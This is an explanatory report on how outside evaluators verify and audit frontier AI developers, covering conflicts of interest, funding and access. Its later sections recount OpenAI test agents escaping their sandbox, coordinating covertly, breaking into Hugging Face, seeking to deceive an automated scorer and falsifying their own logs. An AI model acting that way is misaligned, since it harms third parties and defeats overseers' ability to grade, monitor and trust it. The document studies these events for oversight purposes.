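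In this basic form, the method keeps the model private but exposes the test, because the developer has to see the requests to run them. The score is still fair if the developer committed to the model before seeing the requests, but the evaluator can't safely reuse them to test the next model.

Speed is the bigger obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier system for proving a model's outputs with zero-knowledge proofs as "orders of magnitude slower". If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the test, the eight minutes of work in their comparison would take nearly six days. For now, these proofs look more practical for small models, such as a filter that screens requests, than for frontier models.

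The table compares the options for the test of 1,000 requests.

| Where and how the test runs | What the developer gives up | What the evaluator gives up | Whom or what the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | The model's answers | All 1,000 requests | The developer, to run the stated model and not to reuse the requests |
| On the evaluator's computers | A copy of the model | The score | The evaluator, to keep the model safe and report honestly |
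| In an enclave | The answers or the score, and any code it can't hide | Any code it can't hide | The chip manufacturer, the cloud provider and the enclave's software |
| On the developer's servers, after a commitment | The answers and a fingerprint of the model | All 1,000 requests | The developer, to run the model it committed to |
| On the developer's servers, with a zero-knowledge proof | The score and a fingerprint of the model | All 1,000 requests | The mathematics and the proof software |

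### A verified score can still mislead

A hardware attestation or a proof can establish that a model passed a test, but not that the test was adequate. If a developer proved that its model had behaved well in 300 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same point about rules between states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A verifier can confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit, but showing that the limit addresses the danger requires a separate analysis.

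Enclaves can also make it harder to draw out a model's worst behaviour. Good evaluators change the test when they notice an odd answer. In an enclave, both sides approve the code before it runs, so each change may need another review, and a developer that dislikes the direction of the tests can withhold approval. The two sides could instead approve a broad set of tools at the start and let the evaluator choose among them, but this would make it harder to ensure that the evaluator couldn't extract the model.

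Customers may also use a different model or different settings from those the evaluator tested. The design by Schnabl and colleagues prevents a developer from secretly replacing the model, but only if the developer serves it from an enclave. Their system can also prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but compression can change how a model performs. In their trial, the compressed model answered 51% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 59% for the uncompressed one, and a safety score may change too. A fingerprint check would not have exposed the fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where settings had switched off the bioweapon filters, unless it covered those settings as well as the model.

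None of these methods detects a model or training run that the developer never submits. To find hidden ones, Baker and colleagues suggest checking that a company's declared work accounts for the capacity of its data centres, for instance by measuring how much power the chips draw. They warn that many of the necessary devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and that determined states could probably evade the technical checks until research advances.

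Incident records pose a similar problem. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its logs every day, so that an auditor could tell if someone had altered them after an incident. But the fingerprints would also match if the monitoring had been off and the logs had never recorded the incident. An engineer who knew about the gap could reveal it in an interview. Baker and colleagues can't say how well interviews and whistleblower programmes would work against people determined to lie, but they consider both readier for use than the hardware methods.

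Evaluators inside a company could address some of these gaps by checking that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, or by asking staff which systems the logs leave out. OpenMined is also working on embedded assessments of this kind. Charnock and colleagues credit it and Transluce with 2026 proposals that begin to set technical priorities and pilot methods for them. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

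## Whether the intermediary can be independent

Evaluators who work inside a developer need the company's permission to be there, and the company can withdraw it. People who rely on their reports need to know whether they would publish a finding that the company disliked. An evaluator can fail those people without lying, by choosing a gentler test, dropping a doubtful result or accepting a narrow question, while believing that each choice is reasonable.

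### Money and free computing

Payment is the most familiar source of influence. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its assessment, and NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get more businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. The two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. A harsh report could cost Accenture its other business with Anthropic, which may be worth more than the assessment fee.

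Many evaluators want to rule out such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by Geoffrey Hinton and more than 200 others, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer and no reward that depends on their findings. The Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, is a network of outside evaluators who would gain if developers turned away from large consultancies. But the condition is ordinary in financial auditing, and Accenture appears not to meet it.

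METR and Transluce take no payment from the developers they assess, but they do accept computing power. OpenAI will cover the computing costs of Transluce's pilot and supply devices and a temporary workspace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR uses the free tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A dispute with a developer could therefore disrupt METR's other work too.

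A developer that provides free computing can also influence the result without an open dispute with the evaluator. Models often do better in tests of dangerous abilities when they have a larger computing budget, so a developer that supplies a small one may get a more reassuring result. An evaluator can alert readers to this by reporting the budget it requested and the budget it received. Transluce has promised to do this for access in general.

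### Who gets in and where they may look

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and neither chose an obviously lenient one. Mowshowitz, who often criticises OpenAI, calls its four assessors good picks. But a developer can favour an organisation whose specialty is unlikely to produce embarrassing results, and outsiders rarely learn which candidates it passed over.

OpenAI must also review and approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could use "confidentiality" to keep out a researcher who had criticised it. Transluce can contest a refusal through the same steps as a disputed redaction.

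Control of scope may matter more than editorial freedom, because an evaluator can report only on what it examined. OpenAI selected the training run that METR will assess, but METR will set its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. METR can therefore follow up an odd result in that run's records, but it can't move to another run if an engineer mentions that something worse happened there.

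The Forum's letter recommends that developers embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI has four assessors, which makes it harder to get rid of criticism by dropping one. But they mostly examine different things, so if Transluce misjudged OpenAI's alignment tests, Goodfire might never see the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

### The next invitation and the next job

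Even an unpaid evaluator usually hopes to be invited back. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Transluce expects a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details, so OpenAI will still be able to change the terms of that assessment while Transluce writes its report on the pilot.

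METR's experience with Anthropic suggests otherwise. In May 2026 METR published its view that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, criticising the analysis of a staff survey, among other things. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access that autumn. This one example shows that a developer may tolerate criticism, but not that every developer would or that METR held nothing back. METR and Redwood have acknowledged that, when they wrote up the Hugging Face attack, they worried about discouraging future invitations.

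An evaluator is less exposed to pressure from developers if it can do some of its work without their permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several past tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having had no company involvement. The parameters of these models are public, so METR needed no permission. It can't test an unreleased Anthropic or OpenAI model this way.

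Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at the developer. AI companies can pay far more than a non-profit, and an evaluator who has spent months inside an AI company is an attractive recruit. Transluce's published terms for its OpenAI pilot mention no cooling-off period like the one-year wait required of some senior bank examiners and auditors. METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances the skills a project needs against potential bias.

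Friendship can have a similar effect. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have met the people they assess. Excluding everyone with a former colleague at a developer might leave almost nobody to do the work.

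### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have adopted it voluntarily. Evaluators complete a checklist about the conditions they worked under, including the time they had, whether the developer had organisational or financial control over them, and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio used the checklist to disclose how little time it had to test Astra.

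Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist misses some of the most important conflicts. One question is whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who is considering a job offer from the developer, or who left the developer a week ago, could truthfully answer "no". He compares this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

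Bak-Coleman gives two examples of how this gap matters in practice. He says that one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer about simultaneous employment was "no". He learned of the talks from METR's own process disclosures, although the checklist had no specific question about them. He also says that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's joint assessment of OpenAI and three other developers, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention that person's recent job.

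AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which an evaluator could read as covering both cases. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions it asks. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would add a line or two to the form and remove the doubt.

An assessor's ties to its client's competitors can also create conflicts. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic's investment and OpenAI's reported interest in a takeover could each bias Goodfire's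 work, in opposite directions.

Readers who are told about a conflict still have to guess how much it affected the report. Heart specialists' guideline panels in the United States use a stronger rule, under which a panellist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluation team could likewise let a member who is negotiating for a job with the developer explain its systems to colleagues, but not decide the report's conclusions about those systems.

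### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors whom companies choose and pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator for two years and randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different system.

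Plants in the comparison group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other plants, the researchers made three main changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the auditor could not win the plant's business by being lenient.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not withhold the money if it disliked the report.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading might get caught.

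In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors therefore reported at most about 12% of the violations. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those were over the limit, so a plant with a clean report was more likely than not to be breaking the rule. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were falsifying readings so that plants would pass.

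Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without re-checks might have ended auditors' dependence on the plants but still let them save money by skipping visits. With re-checks alone, plants might have kept hiring the bad auditors that the re-checks exposed.

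| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Embedded assessments in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR and Transluce take no payment |
| Who repeats the work | Seldom anyone | Independent engineers, for a random sample | No routine repetition announced |
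| What the examiner measures | Emissions against a legal limit | The same | Models, safeguards and conduct, mostly against the developer's own claims |

The experiment is strong evidence that dependence on a client can corrupt an examiner's reports and that changing the arrangement can largely fix the problem. It is weaker evidence about how badly AI evaluators behave today. Gujarat's auditors sold a routine service to plants that mainly wanted a certificate, whereas METR and Transluce take no fee, depend on their reputation among researchers, and publish reports that critics read closely.

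The remedy would also be harder to apply to frontier AI. An engineer can measure a chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is aligned. Random assignment is easy with hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a biology specialist is the wrong person to examine a model's internal activations. A regulator could still choose at random among several qualified organisations for each subject.

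Re-checks need the least adaptation. A second evaluator could reread a random tenth of the transcripts the first one scored, or rerun some of the tests. This would require similar access but much less time. The first evaluator would also know that a careless or flattering judgement might be caught.

### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

An examiner can also leave the public uninformed even when it is unbiased and under no pressure. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that never lies, has no competitors and maximizes profit. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal about the products it examines, and sellers then decide whether to pay.

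Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. The certifier reveals only that it has examined a product, and every seller buys a certificate. Buyers then pay 50, the average, for a certified product. If they would assume the worst about a product without a certificate, even a seller with a quality of 0 will pay a fee of 49, because it would otherwise earn nothing. The certifier collects 49 from every seller, and buyers learn nothing about the quality of any product.

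The certifier would earn much less by revealing the exact quality, because weak sellers would stay away. Its most profitable fee would be 25, which only sellers above 50 would pay. A seller at exactly 50 would keep 25 after the fee, the same as it would get without a certificate, since uncertified products would have an average quality of 25. With half the sellers paying 25, the certifier would earn an average of 12.5 per seller, about a quarter of what it earned by revealing nothing. If some products were worse than useless, Lizzeri's certifier would screen those out but would still not distinguish between the rest.

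This result assumes that the certifier has no competitors and can commit to its rule. It also assumes that sellers know their own quality and have no other way to prove it, and that buyers know what the certificate means and think badly of any seller without one. Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

Most of these assumptions fit embedded assessments poorly. METR and Transluce are not trying to maximise profit, several evaluators exist, and developers can publish evidence themselves. Developers also have most of the power to set terms, whereas Lizzeri's certifier sets its own. And the public doesn't assume the worst about a developer without embedded evaluators, so a developer risks less by not having them.

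Lizzeri's result may apply better to a future market in which the law requires companies to buy audits and only a few licensed firms sell them. A bare statement that a company "completed an audit" would suit weak developers, and auditors could charge all of them for it. Competition might not help, because developers could hire whichever auditor demanded least. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists sees a precedent in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Buyers in Lizzeri's model would notice that a lax agency's rating was worth little, but many investors at the time did not. A law could avoid both problems by specifying what an audit report must contain, so that neither the auditor nor the developer could choose an uninformative one.

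### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's independence has limited use if the developer's employees are afraid to talk to it. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

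Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

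Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three fired researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies saying that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

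OpenAI, however, said a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter describes. In a statement quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said it usually keeps employment matters private and saw no use in a public argument. It also agreed with the letter's recommendations on outside assessors and on preserving the ability to monitor models.

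Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the employees shared and the employees may not know everything the company found. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the matter believed the researchers, partly because of the company's record. Their belief is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened. Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November it named METR as one of its four assessors.

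The dismissals can discourage employees from talking to evaluators, whichever account they believe. An employee who thinks OpenAI punished legitimate conversations will avoid them. One who accepts OpenAI's explanation still doesn't know exactly what the three dismissed employees did wrong, and may stay silent to be safe. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, with a promise not to punish anyone who follows them, would help in both cases.

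### Approved contacts and attestation

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has written rules, but they are restrictive. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with unapproved staff, and it can publish what employees tell it only with independent evidence or an attestation.

The attestation rule has a sensible purpose. An engineer may misremember an incident or describe a test that the company abandoned years ago, and a report that presented the remark as fact would mislead readers. Apollo asks for an attestation so that OpenAI can check the remark.

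But a request for attestation may reveal who talked. If only four engineers knew that a monitor had failed, and Apollo had met one of them that week, OpenAI could easily guess Apollo's source. Apollo can protect the engineer by first looking for evidence in the logs, if it has access to the right ones. It can't protect an unapproved employee who comes forward in this way, because it is required to involve OpenAI. That requirement applies to the people who might most want to speak privately because their managers had ignored them.

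The Forum's letter asks for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", which Anthropic already encourages with METR's team. A developer could allow this and still protect its secrets by letting evaluators hear anything relevant to their work and restricting what they may publish, which it already does.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Critics argue that the November pilots fall well short of that. Von Arx told NPR that an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no access to the company's internal messages would hardly be an employee. Korbak, who has a personal dispute with OpenAI, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones, which published another critical account, disclosed that its parent organisation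 is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with them about the facts. It wrote that its pilot will give it internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

OpenAI points to the lack of standards and also says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. A short pilot is a reasonable way to check that the security arrangements work before opening more systems, but it also lets a company claim credit for a promise it hasn't kept. The assessment Transluce hopes to begin in early 2027 will be a better test, because by then OpenAI will have had the experience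 it says it needs.

### Few people and little money

Independent evaluators also need enough people and time to find anything. Apollo had six people at OpenAI for four months, or about two person-years of work. METR had about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its autumn report on the pace of research. OpenAI at first gave the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack only two days on site. They eventually had six days, or 18 person-days if all three attended throughout.

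The shortage extends beyond these teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Each new embedded assessment takes experienced people away from other work. A small team also depends more on the company it is assessing. It has little time to build its own tools or question the company's explanations, so it may have to accept a summary an engineer has already prepared.

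METR is funded by donations, so it does not have to sell assessments to developers. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the evaluations that governments now want. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman argues that evaluators are tied to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations, and that AEF-1 does not require donors' stakes in AI companies to be disclosed. A donor with AI shares has less control over a report than a developer that can withhold access, but readers would still want to know about those shares.

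Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each. METR and Redwood's AI-assisted analysis after the Hugging Face attack cost about $400,000, so the smallest contribution would pay for about 25 analyses of that scale.

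An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and would have to stop assessing a company after a set period. The fund would reproduce two of the Gujarat reforms, outside selection and central payment. It could add the third by reserving part of its budget for repeating other assessors' work.

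Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute to such a pool alongside companies. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, though for now it pays Accenture directly. Government money would make evaluators less dependent on the industry's goodwill, but politicians could cut it. A levy set by law and spent by an independent body would reduce both risks, whereas a developer unhappy with an assessor could stop paying into a voluntary fund.

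Pooled funding would not by itself give assessors access to a developer. If the company can still reject the fund's chosen assessor, or limit it to four days and a list of approved employees, the assessor has the same reasons for caution as before. Rotating assessors would also be difficult while so few organisations can do the work, and a newcomer may need months to understand systems that its predecessor already knew. The fund could reduce that problem by using some of its initial money to train evaluators who have never worked for a developer.

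## What each channel has found in practice

An examiner's independence doesn't guarantee that it will find faults. The best comparison of what different examiners can find comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team of two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee each published an account. The three accounts drew on different evidence and gave conflicting explanations for why the agents attacked.

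### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from inside the target. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but let the agents install software through Artifactory, a package server on OpenAI's network.

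On 8 July agents began leaving one another messages on that server in the names of folders they created. They also found a way through the server to the internet. Two days later one of them found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. On 11 July agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return unrelated files, and then ran their own commands on those servers. OpenAI calculates in its technical report that the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

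### What the victim could see

Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system that had carried out thousands of actions, stolen credentials and reached internal data. Hugging Face didn't know which model the system used, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. In fact, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

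Later that month Hugging Face published a detailed timeline. The summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face recovered them from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own records. It could say which weaknesses the agents had exploited and that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym or another cybersecurity test.

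These records were much better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's writers, who noticed that the agents had only simulated each destructive cloud command. That suggests they weren't trying to cause damage. Hugging Face believed their goal was to steal the test's solutions, but had to infer this from their actions because it couldn't read their reasoning.

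Hugging Face also struggled to find a model for the investigation. It first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. METR's team later ran into similar filters at OpenAI, but OpenAI could switch them off for the team. Outsiders who investigate without a developer's help may need a model they can run themselves.

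The two companies established the connection by comparing their records. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

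A victim's evidence doesn't fit neatly into either channel. Hugging Face could collect its logs and publish its findings without anyone's permission, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret. But outsiders get such evidence only after a model has harmed someone, and only if the victim notices.

### What OpenAI disclosed about itself

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its agents' role on 21 July and published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. The report contains some of the most damaging facts about the company's conduct. Agents had been leaving notes on Artifactory since May, when one asked others to upload a file it needed but couldn't reach. After that, OpenAI's staff or systems noticed something wrong at least four times.

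| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The report's chronology gives no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the network, and responders linked this to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
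| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's identities | Staff investigated, stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. In July OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, but agents set up a new message board the day after testing resumed. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

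OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that made it look careless, so this part of its account is fairly credible. It also includes more than an outsider could have learned from Hugging Face's logs. But OpenAI published it only after the attack meant it could no longer stay silent, and readers can't tell whether the list of warnings is complete. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR's team could not check the list because it had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

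Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents. Without the prompt, a reader might suspect that OpenAI had carelessly invited the agents to use any method. METR's team filled part of this gap by reporting that OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned them that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and then worked hard to get around it.

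### What the agents' reasoning revealed

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what METR learned from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. METR also had 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

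The team corrected the public explanation of the agents' motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

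OpenAI had not turned on such a check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack stemmed largely from a mistaken belief about how OpenAI was grading them. Nobody could have learned this from Hugging Face's logs.

METR's evidence suggests that Hugging Face may have been partly right. The team had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' records. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The two motives were often hard to separate, and the investigators didn't have time to inspect the classifications carefully.

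The agents' motive affects what a developer should repair. If they had only wanted the answers, better protection for the answer key might have been enough. METR's account suggests that the tasks themselves need repair, because the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's figures, as reported by Forlini, also fit this explanation, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%.

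Access to the reasoning also let the investigators check whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong, and many did. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. The team found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

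Agents had also learned to falsify their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had disguised an action so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases the team found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. But the team could not rule out more skilful falsification that it had missed.

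Falsified logs are a problem for both channels. A developer that publishes statistics from them will unintentionally mislead its readers, and an auditor examining them may confirm the mistake. In October METR recommended that developers treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. Before relying on the logs, an auditor would then need to test whether agents can alter them.

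### How the findings changed over three visits

OpenAI originally planned to host the investigators for two days and started them with about 80 transcripts it had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

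During a second visit in early August, they tested this by randomly sampling 100 messages and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could initially trace only three of those to a transcript in its set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which is a sensible way to find dramatic events but gives little indication of how typical they were.

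OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. A simple search had selected every agent that appeared to have used the main message board. This time the team could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in its set, though six of the matches were less certain. If agents outside the set had written 5% of all messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of those messages only about 4% of the time. The team could therefore reasonably say that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, provided that the AI agents it used had traced the messages correctly.

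The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their records. They also worked out that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. If the team had published after the planned two days, its report would have been honest but would have missed some of the most important facts.

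OpenAI deserves credit for providing the larger set. It had turned down a similar request on 3 August because collecting the data would take substantial additional time. The team had agreed to continue as long as it could describe the limitation. After the second draft reported that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity, OpenAI found more. The right to tell readers what is missing may give an evaluator some leverage even when it can't demand data.

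The investigators still had only six days to cover so much material, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other attackers had approved the change. The team saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

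The investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and made inaccessible to its own researchers too. They could study what the agents had done, but they couldn't test whether the same agents would have behaved well if one condition had been different, such as if every task had been possible.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its own logs and those from the agents' outside base | Its network records, alerts and internal investigation | Transcripts with reasoning, the message board and conversations with staff |
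| Who attacked | An AI system it could not at first identify | Mainly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol agents | About 700 agents, the vast majority running on the internal model |
| Why they attacked | To steal the test's solutions | To solve the evaluation tasks | Mainly to learn how to deceive the scorer |
| Earlier warnings at OpenAI | Not visible to it | Several, from May onwards | Largely outside the agreed scope |
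| An important gap | The agents' reasoning | The prompt | How training produced the behaviour |

In July METR had set out what it thought an investigation like this should cover. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expected that this could take weeks or months. It also saw value in narrower investigations that give the public basic facts sooner, and its investigation at OpenAI was closer to this narrower kind.

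The investigation's clearest benefit was to public knowledge, and it is hard to show that it made OpenAI's models safer. By the time the team arrived on 29 July, OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym, blocked its research environment's access to Artifactory, and stopped training and running the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI says the team's work informed its own analysis, but it has not identified a safeguard it added as a result.

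### METR's wider reviews

Before the attack, METR had investigated whether companies' own agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during four weeks in February and March.

METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

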